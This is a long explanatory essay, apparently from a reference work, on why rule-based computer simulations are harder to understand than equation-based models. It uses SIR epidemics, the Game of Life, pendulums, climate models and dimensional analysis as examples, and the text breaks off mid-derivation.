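# The opacity of rule-based simulations compared with the interpretability of equations in science

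## Equations and simulated rules as scientific models

A scientific model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which people study to learn about that part. Many models are equations. Others are computer programs that apply a list of rules to a starting situation, then apply them again to each result, sometimes millions of times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* traces the scientific use of computer simulation to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. The method has since spread to fields as different as astrophysics and sociology.

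Scientists who use simulations often cannot tell why a result came out as it did, even when they wrote every rule themselves. Philosophers call this the opacity of simulations, which Beisbart (2021) roughly describes as the difficulty people have in accessing a simulation's workings. Equations are usually considered easier to interpret because a trained reader can often see from an equation which quantity affects which, but whether they deserve this reputation is disputed. Epidemiology is a useful first example because epidemiologists model the same outbreak with both equations and simulated rules.

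### An epidemic in three equations

Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, trace the mathematical study of epidemics to 1760, when Daniel Bernoulli modelled how well variolation, a forerunner of vaccination, worked against smallpox. The model that students usually meet first is younger. Kermack and McKendrick published it in 1927, and it goes by the initials SIR because it sorts a population into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. Three equations give the traffic between the groups:

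dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left-hand side of each is a rate of change, in people per day. The symbols stand for these quantities:

| Symbol | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| S | people who can still catch the disease | people |
| I | people who have it and can pass it on | people |
| R | people who have recovered and are immune | people |
| N | the whole population, S + I + R | people |
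| t | time | days |
| β | transmission rate: how many others one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible | per day |
| γ | recovery rate; 1/γ is the average length of an infection | per day |

The infection term, βSI/N, is the number of new infections per day. Each infected person would pass the disease to β others a day if everyone else could catch it. Only a fraction S/N of the population can, so each infected person infects βS/N others a day, and I infected people cause βSI/N new infections. The first equation subtracts this term and the second adds it, because people who leave the susceptible group join the infected group.

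For measles, *BioDynaMo* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2021) uses two figures from the medical literature, an infection that lasts 8 days and 12.9 further infections from one case in a wholly susceptible population. γ is therefore 1/8, or 0.125 per day, and β is 12.9 times that, about 1.61 per day. In a town of 1,000 people with 10 infected and 990 susceptible, the equations then give about 16 new infections and 1.25 recoveries a day. The results can include fractions of a person because S, I and R are smooth quantities that approximate head counts. The approximation works best in large populations, where chance events matter little.

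The model takes a good deal for granted. Eshtewy and colleagues list a large, closed population with no births, deaths or migration during the outbreak; no delay between catching the disease and passing it on; permanent immunity after recovery; and even mixing, so that any infected person is as likely to meet one susceptible person as another. (They also write the infection term as βSI, without dividing by N. With S and I as head counts, that gives β a different unit, per person per day, and a value of β copied from one version into the other will produce nonsense.)

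An equation-based model, such as SIR, consists of statements, usually in algebra or calculus, about how named quantities depend on one another or change.

### The same epidemic, person by person

BioDynaMo is a software platform for simulating large numbers of interacting individuals, and Breitwieser and colleagues used it to model the SIR epidemic without the equations. Each simulated person has a position in a three-dimensional box and one of the three states, and follows three rules. A susceptible person within a set distance (the infection radius) of an infected person catches the disease with a fixed probability. An infected person recovers with a fixed probability at every step. Everybody moves at random, up to a maximum distance per step, and anyone who leaves the box on one side re-enters on the opposite side.

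A rule-based simulation is a computer model that starts from a state and repeatedly applies stated update rules to its parts. If the parts stand for individuals, such as people, animals or firms, it is an agent-based model. Social scientists built early agent-based models in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), while ecologists developed the same method and called it individual-based modelling.

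A run is one execution of the program from a given starting state. The user places the people, marks some of them as infected and starts the program, which applies the rules to every person at each step. The measles version had 2,010 people and 1,000 steps, so a run applied the rules to individual people about two million times and took roughly half a second. A run produces a state and a position for every person at every step. This is too much to read, so modellers count the susceptible, infected and recovered people at each step and plot the counts as three curves, similar to those the equations give. The rules involve chance, so the curves differ slightly from run to run, and Breitwieser and colleagues averaged ten runs for each disease.

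The averages followed the equations closely, both for measles and for seasonal influenza, where one case leads to only 1.3 others. The recovery probability came directly from γ, but the infection radius, the infection probability and the limit on movement have no direct counterparts in the equations, and Breitwieser and colleagues used an automated search to find values for them. If they chose values to match the equations' own curves, as seems likely, the agreement shows only that these rules can produce an SIR epidemic under some settings, not that they would under most. If people barely move, for instance, an infected person soon runs out of susceptible neighbours, and the even mixing that the equations assume no longer holds. None of the three rules contains β; the infection radius, infection probability and movement together determine the pace of the epidemic.

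Agent-based models are useful where the assumption of even mixing is plainly false. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich 2010) describes a simulated smallpox outbreak in Portland, Oregon, which Eubank and colleagues published in 2004. The simulation used a database of about 181,000 locations, each with an activity such as work, shopping or school and a maximum occupancy, along with the times at which every simulated inhabitant entered and left each place during the day. A traffic simulator generated these data from the US census. The modellers then infected some of the inhabitants and observed how the disease spread through the city. A model of three equations could not include this much detail, and no person could remember it all.

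Rule-based simulations can also be far simpler than a simulated epidemic. A cellular automaton is a rule-based simulation on a grid, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. John von Neumann devised the first, with 29 possible states per cell, while looking for a system that could copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes one with only two states, in which each student in a row wears a hat to the next class if and only if exactly one of the two classmates beside her is wearing one now. If only the middle student in a long row wears a hat in the first class, the two students beside her wear hats in the second and she does not. In the third class, the only hats are two seats from the middle on each side, and in the fourth they are one and three seats from the middle on each side. If each class is drawn as a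 row of black and white squares below the previous one, triangles nested inside triangles appear after a few dozen classes, although the rule contains nothing about triangles.

### Step-by-step solutions and trained networks

The contrast between equations and rules is less clear when the equations can't be solved analytically. An analytic solution is a formula that gives the model's behaviour for any time and any starting values. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich point out that anyone who has one can be certain what the model will do in any circumstance. But only fairly simple models have analytic solutions. For the rest, a computer starts from the initial values, uses the equations to calculate the changes over a very short time, adds them on and repeats. This produces a long list of numbers rather than a formula.

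SIR itself is usually calculated step by step, since no simple formula gives the number of people infected on a given day. For the measles town, a computer that advances a whole day at a time adds 16 new infections to the original 10 cases, subtracts 1.25 recoveries and arrives at about 25 infected after one day. That is much too low, because the newly infected start infecting others before the day is over. Steps of a tenth of a day give about 39, and shorter steps come closer to the true solution of about 43. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer can only approximate the solution of continuous equations, to whatever accuracy the user wants, although people often say it "solves" them. Even the programming language, or the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, can sometimes change the result.

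Large simulations of this type also include parts that no theory supplies. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and many clouds are smaller than a box. Climate scientists therefore use a shortcut called a parameterisation. In a crude version, this is a number that relates the average cloudiness of a box to its average humidity. So a climate model combines physical equations for the large-scale flow of air with these shortcuts, and a computer calculates both in steps that nobody could check by hand. A lack of equations therefore cannot fully explain why simulations are opaque.

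A neural network is a model made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training on data. In a typical network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds up the results, puts the sum through a fixed function and passes the output on. Training adjusts the strengths a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on many examples with known answers. For instance, somebody could train a network on years of case counts to forecast next week's. Eshtewy and colleagues report that researchers already combine machine learning with epidemic models to estimate parameters and improve forecasts.

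A simulation and a trained network both do a great many small, easy calculations, but people choose the simulation's rules. Breitwieser and colleagues, for example, wrote the rule that infected people recover with a certain probability, and they can give a reason for it. Training sets the individual connection strengths in a network, and none of them needs to correspond to a recovery time, a transmission rate or any other named quantity.

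### How the dispute arose

The complaint that simulations are hard to understand is older than most of the philosophy about them. In the early 1960s Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, built a computer model of a hypothetical firm deciding how much to produce and what prices to charge. Bonini could generate many years of decisions in a short time and alter the firm or its surroundings at will, but he could not explain the firm's behaviour. "We cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model," he wrote in his dissertation of 1963. William Starbuck, a fellow student who had abandoned a similar project, later generalised this admission and called it Bonini's paradox. As Starbuck (2004) presents it in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, the more realistic a model becomes, the harder it is to understand, until it is no easier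 to follow than the process it was supposed to clarify. Starbuck also considered having the program record its calculations, but this doesn't help much, because a simulation takes so many tiny steps that the record becomes another large body of data to analyse.

Bonini's model was hard to follow because it had many interlocking parts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, by contrast, studied very simple programs, including cellular automata, and reported in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that some of the simplest behaved in ways as complex as anything he had seen. The book's opening chapter proposes a science based on the general kinds of rules found in simple programs, rather than on the equations physics had used for three centuries. Many scientists received the book harshly, but its observation about simple programs complicates Bonini's paradox, since it suggests that reducing a model to a few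 rules doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what it does.

The term "opacity" in this debate comes largely from Paul Humphreys. His 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, as summarized in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treats a computation as epistemically opaque when it runs too fast for people to follow in detail or when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation: Hot New Issues or Same Old Stew?*, leaned towards the view that simulation raises no new philosophical issues. Humphreys (2008) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that it does raise new issues, about both knowledge and method. Economists, meanwhile, had mostly avoided simulation. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) observed that economists readily let a computer carry out a long calculation but regard simulation models as suspect, and attributed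 this to a belief that understanding a model consists in working through its derivation oneself.

This history raises two questions. The first is whether equation-based models and rule-based simulations explain things in different ways, or offer the same kind of explanation in forms that people find easier or harder to follow. The second is what people fail to know or understand about a simulation, and how closely that resembles what they fail to understand about a trained neural network.

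## What it means for a model to be opaque

In the person-by-person measles simulation that Breitwieser and colleagues ran, the computer applied the rules about two million times in half a second. Someone who checked one application every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need almost eight months to check them all. Philosophers of science mostly agree that simulations like this are opaque, but they disagree about what opacity is. It could be that people don't know the steps, or that they can't check them. A deeper problem could be that people would still not understand the result after checking every step.

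### Steps that nobody knows

Most later writers start from a definition by Humphreys, who defined opacity for computations in a 2004 book and extended the definition to processes in general in a reply to Frigg and Reiss. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter to what the person is trying to find out.

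This kind of opacity can be temporary. A student who can't follow a proof on Monday may know every step by Friday. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements human nature prevents a person from ever knowing in full. On this view, most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce. In a passage of the 2004 book quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys traced all the opacity in this area to the need for computational speed and concluded that computational science must stop insisting on transparency.

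The words "or group" matter because people have long divided up calculations that were too big for one person. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the teams of human calculators who produced huge mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each calculator needed to understand only one small task, but the mathematician in charge could, in principle, check every step. Nobody can do that for a modern simulation, however large the staff.

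In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds the definition unclear on two points. It does not specify what a person has to know about an element, which could be that it exists, what it does in the calculation, or whether its result is correct. It also does not specify which elements are relevant, and here Beisbart sees a dilemma. The measles run can illustrate it. If the elements are the 1,000 time steps, and what matters about each is how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered, the run is not opaque, because a patient modeller can read 1,000 rows of counts in an afternoon. If the elements are the individual additions and multiplications, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each is relevant, and Humphreys himself allowed that leaving out details can improve understanding.

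### Steps that nobody can check

Durán and Formanek (2018) offered a repair in *Grounds for Trust*. They treat a run as a long argument that leads from the model's starting state and assumptions to the result. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument, and a run is opaque to people who do not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them. People lack access if, for example, the computer discards intermediate values faster than anyone could read them. They cannot survey the steps if all the values are available but there are too many for anyone to check. The steps of a very short program can be both accessible and surveyable. A programmer who knows the hardware and writes a few lines of machine code to display "hello world" can justify everything the computer does with them.

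The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a shared border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations has a property called reducibility. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof is not surveyable, because no mathematician could show this by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey the configurations and just used a computer to do it.

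For simulations, the new definition avoids the dilemma about large and small elements, because a long run is too much to check by hand however it is divided. The definition also specifies that knowing an element means having checked that it is correct, and it gives "essential" opacity a more definite sense. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean impossible for someone with limited time, space and mental capacity, since it is logically possible for a person to check two billion multiplications.

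Beisbart objects that the definition gives a new name to an old task. Engineers call it verification, which means making sure that a program correctly works out the consequences of its model. They have known for decades that they can't do this by hand, so they test the program on problems with known answers. For example, an epidemic program with the infection probability set to zero should produce no new cases. Beisbart also objects that Durán and Formanek build one cause of the difficulty in understanding simulations into the meaning of "opacity". If there are other causes, a definition about checking will miss them.

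### A scientist who has checked everything

To show that there are other reasons, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked that each follows correctly from the ones before. The simulation is transparent to her by Durán and Formanek's standard, but Beisbart argues that she may still lack two things.

Susan may not see how the steps are connected. Suppose that a variable v rises above 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. Susan knows all of these values, but she may not know that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one, because she also remembers millions of other values that had nothing to do with it.

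Susan may also be unable to answer what-if questions, which ask how the result would differ if some condition had been different. In the measles simulation, she could report who infected whom at step 340, but checking that run wouldn't tell her how many people would have caught the disease if the infection radius had been a tenth smaller. To find out, she would have to work through the altered run too. Perhaps anyone who can check two million steps could do that, but it is a second task, and she could have finished the first without being able to do it. According to Beisbart, she lacks understanding, and on this point the thought experiment seems right, because a list of correct steps covers only what happened in one run.

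Beisbart therefore goes back to the ordinary meaning of the word. Something opaque is hard to see through or hard to understand, and a method's opacity is its tendency to resist knowledge and understanding of why its results arise. To know why a simulation gave a certain result, a scientist needs only to know the starting state, the rules or equations of the model, and that the program carries them out properly. The first two are easy to know, and good testing can usually establish the third. An explanation in terms of the arithmetic, or of the currents in the machine's circuits, would be far too long for anyone to know, but scientists rarely need one. Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which requires several abilities. Simulations make two of them very difficult, namely working out how the result would change if the explanation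 were slightly different, and working backwards from a slightly different result to what would have explained it.

On the resulting definition, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists have difficulty knowing and understanding why its typical results arise. Beisbart means scientists who built the simulation themselves and have just run it for the first time, so their difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of the code. The definition applies to laboratory experiments and machine learning as well as simulations. It also makes opacity a matter of degree. The drawback is that a long piece of algebra or a particle accelerator is somewhat opaque too, and that an unqualified claim that simulations are opaque has to mean that they exceed some standard that depends on the context.

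### Game of Life: simple rules and checkable steps

The definitions differ most clearly on small cases such as John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In Conway's Game of Life, a straight row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A row of four becomes a ring of six cells after two steps and never changes again. A row of five becomes four separate rows of three after six steps, and each of these flips back and forth. A row of six dies out completely after twelve steps, although someone who had seen the earlier results might expect it to leave something bigger still.

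Anyone with squared paper can check all twelve steps, and Humphreys notes that the first versions of the game were done by hand. A run this short is therefore not opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition. It is slightly opaque by Beisbart's, because someone who had completely checked the rows of three, four and five would still have to work out the row of six from the beginning. A defender of the checking definition could answer that the twelve steps are the whole explanation. That may be true of the row of six, but those steps don't help explain what happens to the row of seven.

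Beisbart uses the Game of Life to argue against another definition, which Humphreys proposed with Ramón Alvarado in 2017. Under this definition, a representation is opaque if people cannot scrutinise and understand the states of the system, or the rules that lead from one state to the next. The Game of Life would be transparent because its states and rules are very simple, yet its results are still very hard to understand.

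### A pendulum with large and small swings

Opacity can also vary within a single model, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, illustrates this with a pendulum. If θ is the angle of the string from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, the pendulum obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

The first term is the rate at which the pendulum's angular speed changes. Standard methods do not solve this equation, so a computer approximates the motion in small steps of time, and San Pedro counts the result as a simulation with all the usual opacity. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ when the angle is in radians. At 10 degrees they differ by about half a per cent. A physicist can therefore replace one with the other and solve the simpler equation exactly:

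θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Here θ₀ is the pendulum's release angle. San Pedro considers the derivation of this formula fully transparent, and the formula also passes Beisbart's test. A reader can see from it, for instance, that a string four times as long makes each swing take twice as long. San Pedro concludes that opacity comes in degrees, that modellers can reduce it with expert knowledge, and that Humphreys was wrong to treat every simulation as necessarily opaque.

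A natural objection is that a pendulum with a formula is no longer a computer simulation, so the example is irrelevant to simulations. San Pedro answers first that a simulation, in a broad sense, includes the choice of a model, the simplifications and the display of the results, all of which are still present. The second answer is that a computer evaluating the formula produces a table of numbers, much as the step-by-step method does. This isn't convincing, because the formula makes the small swings easy to understand, and the step-by-step method produces its table without it. San Pedro also concedes that the opacity may only have moved from the computation to the expert knowledge that justifies the shortcut, and that such approximations can add uncertainty to a model. For example, nothing in the formula shows that a pendulum released at 90 degrees takes about 18 per cent longer over each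 swing than it predicts.

Mathematicians can solve the pendulum's full equation exactly, even for large swings, with elliptic functions, which few students now learn. Frigg and Reiss suggested that if somebody invented new functions to solve a currently intractable model, the model's relation to the world would stay the same. Humphreys replied that it would change, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Elliptic functions remove this opacity for the pendulum, but only for people who know how to use them, so the same equation can be opaque to one competent physicist and fairly transparent to another.

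### A climate model made of equations

No such functions are available for a climate model, which mixes physical equations with parameterisations such as the cloud scheme. Beisbart's main example of opacity is HadCM3, a model from the British Met Office. It calculates the atmosphere and the ocean separately, and they affect each other once per simulated day. Simulations with it have covered 400 years in half-hour steps, or about seven million steps.

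Jonathan Gregory and Jason Lowe reported in 2000 that the global average sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A climate scientist can know why the model gives this figure, in an undemanding sense, if they know the model and its starting state, and that the program works. But nobody can tell by inspecting the equations what the figure would have been with a different cloud scheme, or which change to the model would have brought it down to 0.32 metres. The equations have no analytic solution, and there are far too many steps to work through by hand.

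The climate model HadCM3 is opaque because nobody can get from its assumptions to its results without going through the whole calculation. A large run of the Game of Life is opaque for the same reason, although it follows a few rules about neighbouring cells and HadCM3 is based on the equations of physics.

Scientists could change the cloud scheme and run the model again, as climate scientists often do with their models, and Beisbart considers this objection at length. One answer is that runs take a long time. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours to simulate a month, so simulating 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Supercomputers share the work among many processors, but each what-if question still needs another run, and Beisbart's definition requires only that understanding be difficult. A stronger answer comes from work by Matthew Collins and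 colleagues, who altered various settings in the ocean part of the model to see how this affected future climate. Some of the results barely changed. Running the model had answered their what-if questions, but they still did not have an explanation, and they ended their 2007 paper by naming understanding why as the next stage of the work.

Johannes Lenhard raises a subtler version of the objection. He holds that modellers can gain a feel for a model by running it many times and watching how the pictures change. Beisbart accepts that this helps. But it takes a great many runs, and it usually teaches people only the direction of an effect, such as more rain when some setting goes up, while they often want to know its size too. Beisbart leaves open whether a scientist with a computer should count as a single knower, for whom a new run is just a way of thinking, an idea that Teller's defence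 of the four-colour proof had already suggested.

Climate models are also hard to understand because of their size. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), they have more than a million lines of code and draw on dozens of scientific fields, and no individual scientist fully understands all the inner workings of one. Lenhard and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that experts on the clouds, the ice and the oceans cannot each vouch for their own part of a complex climate model, because evidence bears on the model as a whole. When the model reproduces the observed climate, or fails to, scientists often cannot tell which part is responsible. Lenhard and Winsberg call this a form of holism, and they think it makes an analytic understanding of these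 models extremely difficult or even impossible.

*Fixing High-ECS Models* summarises the reason Lenhard and Winsberg give, which they call fuzzy modularity. A climate model's modules interact so much that nobody can judge them separately. Julian Newman takes nearly the opposite view. According to Durán and Formanek, he blames opacity on poor software engineering and expects well-designed modular programs to be free of it, because programmers can find and correct errors module by module. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one part from people who work on another. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument suggests a further problem for Newman, which is that tidy code makes it easier to see what each module does but doesn't stop the modules in a climate model from affecting one another.

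Some recent climate models offer a practical test of how serious this opacity is. They give implausibly high values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether, if Lenhard and Winsberg are right, scientists can find the cause and repair these models piece by piece, as they would hope to. Some success would not refute Lenhard and Winsberg entirely, because they allow that analytic understanding may be extremely difficult rather than impossible. But it would show that modellers can reduce the difficulty.

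### Trust without transparency

If nobody can check a simulation's steps or identify which part of it accounts for its successes, it is fair to ask why anyone should believe its results. Durán compares this with mathematics, where people justify a theorem by surveying its proof, but nobody can survey the run of an algorithm that way. Durán and Formanek take this threat seriously, pointing out that scientists would have little reason to use simulations if they couldn't trust the results.

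Scientists have often used simulations that nobody could follow in detail. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of some Monte Carlo simulations in physics, which rely on random numbers. It suggests treating opacity as a practical matter and weighing the benefit of a result against the effort of checking it. Many users face that choice, but a useful result may still be false, and this comparison doesn't establish when people are justified in believing the result.

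Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are likewise justified in believing a simulation's results, without inspecting its steps, if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

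They do need reasons to think that the simulation is reliable, and Winsberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, warns that the results of simulations are "not automatically reliable". Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, where validation means comparing the results with measurements of the real system
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share
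- the past successes and failures of the techniques that went into the simulation
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness is a study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two very different models. One was an agent-based model with detailed population data. The other divided the world into regions linked by travel and assumed even mixing within groups. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although in the regional model 5 to 10 per cent more of the population caught the disease. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to trust the timing in both models. It is some reason, but the two shared their initial conditions, and models can also agree because they share a mistake. Ajelli and colleagues traced the difference in infections to the regional model's assumption of even mixing,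 so they learned something about why the results differed by comparing two opaque models.

Durán and Formanek's theory has a regress problem, since a check is only as reliable as the method behind it. A simulation of housing segregation that starts from random positions is no use if the random number generator is faulty. Goldman did not require people to justify the reliability of a reliable process, but Durán and Formanek do, because scientists argue about their checks. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of justifications ends.

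*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) extended computational reliabilism to medical AI. More recent criticism concerns the people who use the results. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person but not in another. Schmidt and Blatt add that the reliability required depends on what is at stake, and they doubt that a good record can replace an explanation in every sensitive use.

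Long-range climate simulations have less of a record, because no one can yet compare a projection for 2100 with the sea level of 2100. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that validation data are scarce in climate science and that expert knowledge plays a larger role there, but they also call expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source of reliability for most simulations. The case for believing the 0.44-metre projection must therefore draw on tests of the program, comparisons with past climate and agreement among models, as well as expert judgement.

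Even an excellent track record would not resolve Susan's difficulty. The owner of a reliable espresso machine can count on good coffee, but she can't learn from the machine's record what a coarser grind would do, or which part to replace when the coffee turns bitter. Beisbart describes similar needs in science. Modellers who understand why a result arose can use that knowledge to find a bug, and they may be able to apply the same explanation to the real system. A scientist may be fully justified in believing a simulation's result without being able to answer any what-if questions about it. Durán and Formanek set out to show when a belief is justified, not when a person understands, so this objection limits their theory without refuting it.

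## What units and named quantities do in an explanation

People can often answer what-if questions about an equation before solving it, provided its symbols stand for measurable quantities. Physicists and engineers usually do this with dimensional analysis, which uses only the dimensions of the quantities. A quantity's dimension is its type, such as length, mass or time, regardless of the unit. Speed, for example, has the dimension of length divided by time, whether it is measured in knots or kilometres per hour.

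### Checking an equation

The simplest use of dimensions is to catch mistakes. Nobody can add three metres to two seconds, so the terms of an ordinary physical equation should all have the same dimension, which is called dimensional consistency. In the SIR model, the infection term βSI/N multiplies a rate per day (β) by two numbers of people (S and I) and divides by a third (N). The result is in people per day, the same units as the rate of change it contributes to. Someone who drops the N but keeps the same β gets people squared per day, which signals a mistake. With the measles figures, the faulty term gives about 16,000 new infections a day in a town of 1,000 people.

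Consistency is a good working rule, but Lange (2009), in *Dimensional Explanations*, shows that it isn't quite the property that matters. If a body starts from rest with a constant acceleration a, then after time t it has a speed v = at and has covered a distance s such that v² = 2as. It follows that

v² − 2as = v − at

because both sides are zero. The left side has the dimension of speed squared and the right side that of speed, yet the equation is true in metres, feet or any other unit. Lange calls a relation dimensionally homogeneous if it holds in any system of units. The schoolbook rule that a falling body covers 16t² fails this test because it works only in feet and seconds. It passes if the bare number 16 becomes a quantity, 16 feet per second squared.

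### The period of a pendulum

Homogeneity is a surprisingly strong restriction. Suppose a physicist has forgotten how to solve the pendulum's equation but is confident that the period T, the time for one full swing there and back, depends on nothing except the string's length L, the acceleration due to gravity g, the mass m of the weight and the angle of release. The angle has no dimension, since it is one length (along the arc) divided by another (the radius). The others have these dimensions, where each number is a power:

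| | T | L | g | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| time | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If T is proportional to Lᵃgᵇmᶜ, the powers on the two sides have to match in every row. The mass row gives c = 0. The time row gives 1 = −2b, so b is −1/2, and the length row gives a + b = 0, so a is 1/2. Therefore

T = C√(L/g)

where C is a number without units. Mass drops out because no other quantity on the list contains any mass, so nothing could cancel the kilograms.

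This argument does not give the value of C, which may depend on the release angle in any way. Solving the equation for small swings gives C = 2π, and C is larger for wide swings. But a table of C, calculated once for each angle, would work for a pendulum of any length and weight, on the Moon as well as on the Earth. Without the dimensional argument, somebody might run a separate simulation for every combination of angle, length, weight and gravity.

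The general rule is the Buckingham pi theorem. A homogeneous relation between n quantities with k independent dimensions is equivalent to a relation between n − k dimensionless numbers, which are combinations whose units cancel. The pendulum has five quantities and three dimensions, which leaves two dimensionless numbers, gT²/L and the release angle.

An argument from units depends on starting with the right list of quantities. For a pendulum swinging in oil, the list must also include the oil's density, a second quantity whose units include mass. The ratio of the weight's mass to the mass of a cube of oil with sides as long as the string has no units, so the period could depend on it. A physicist who leaves air off the list must already know that air has little effect on the period.

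### The energy of an atomic explosion

The most famous example of dimensional analysis concerns the first atomic bomb test, called Trinity, which took place in New Mexico in July 1945. A large amount of energy E, released almost at a point, drives a spherical shock wave into air of density ρ. After time t the wave has a radius R. Energy is mass times length squared divided by time squared, and density is mass divided by length cubed. Four quantities with three dimensions make a single dimensionless number, Et²/(ρR⁵). With no other dimensionless number for it to depend on, it must have a fixed value, K. Hence

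E = KρR⁵/t²

and, if K is not far from 1, R ≈ (Et²/ρ)^(1/5).

The British physicist G. I. Taylor measured the fireball's radius in declassified photographs and published the results in the second part of *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*. Twenty-five milliseconds after detonation, the radius was 130 metres. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre and K set to 1, the formula gives about 7.4 × 10¹³ joules, or about 17,500 tons of TNT. Taylor's preferred estimate, based on the whole series of photographs, was 16,800 tons.

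These two numbers are close partly by luck. Taylor used a K of 0.856, which would reduce the estimate from this one photograph to about 15,000 tons. The fifth power also magnifies errors in the radius, so a reading of 140 metres would have raised the estimate from 17,500 tons to about 25,000. Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, remeasured the photographs with modern software. Their radius for one early image differed from Taylor's by 2.3 metres, which changed the energy estimate by around 3,000 tons. They also cite a more recent estimate of 22,100 tons, based on chemical traces of the bomb in samples from the site.

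The powers in the formula are better established than the estimate of the energy. A bomb with twice the energy should produce a fireball only about 15 per cent wider at the same time after detonation. The radius should also grow as the two-fifths power of time, which can be checked without knowing E or K. Taylor's table gives a radius of 106.5 metres at 15 thousandths of a second, so the radius at 62 thousandths should be 188 metres, and the photographs show 185.

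Taylor did not use the dimensional argument that textbooks often credit to him, as Mone and Seshadri emphasise. In 1941, four years before the test, he started from the equations for the motion of a gas and assumed that the blast keeps the same internal pattern as it expands. This gave him three equations for how pressure, density and speed vary between the shock front and the centre, which he solved numerically, moving inwards in steps of a fiftieth of the radius. He needed this calculation to find K, which depends on the ratio of air's two specific heats, a dimensionless number. Over the values of this ratio that Taylor considered, K falls from 1.73 to 0.49, and the estimated energy from 34,000 tons to 9,500. Dimensional analysis cannot narrow that range because it gives the powers in the formula but not the constant, which has to be calculated step by step or measured.

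The list of quantities leaves out atmospheric pressure. Including it would add a second dimensionless number, and the simple formula would no longer follow. Taylor could ignore it because the pressure at the shock front was about 4,100 atmospheres when the fireball's radius was 30 metres. He warned that the analysis stops being accurate once that pressure falls to about 10 atmospheres.

### An epidemic without a run

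The SIR equations are more informative still, because they specify how the quantities are related as well as what they are. Take a transmission rate β of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day, so that an infection lasts five days on average. The ratio β/γ has no units. It is the basic reproduction number R₀, the number of people whom one case infects when everyone else is susceptible, and here it is 2.5. (It has nothing to do with the R for recovered people.)

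At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected people grows at a rate of 0.3 per day and doubles every ln 2/0.3, or 2.3, days. It starts to fall when S/N drops below γ/β, or 40 per cent, because each infected person then causes fewer new cases per day than the recovery rate. If 60 per cent of people are immune before the disease arrives, the number of infected people cannot grow. If only half are immune, it can grow, but it takes 14 days to double at first.

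To find out how many people catch the disease in the end, divide the first equation by the third. Time disappears, leaving

dS/dR = −R₀S/N

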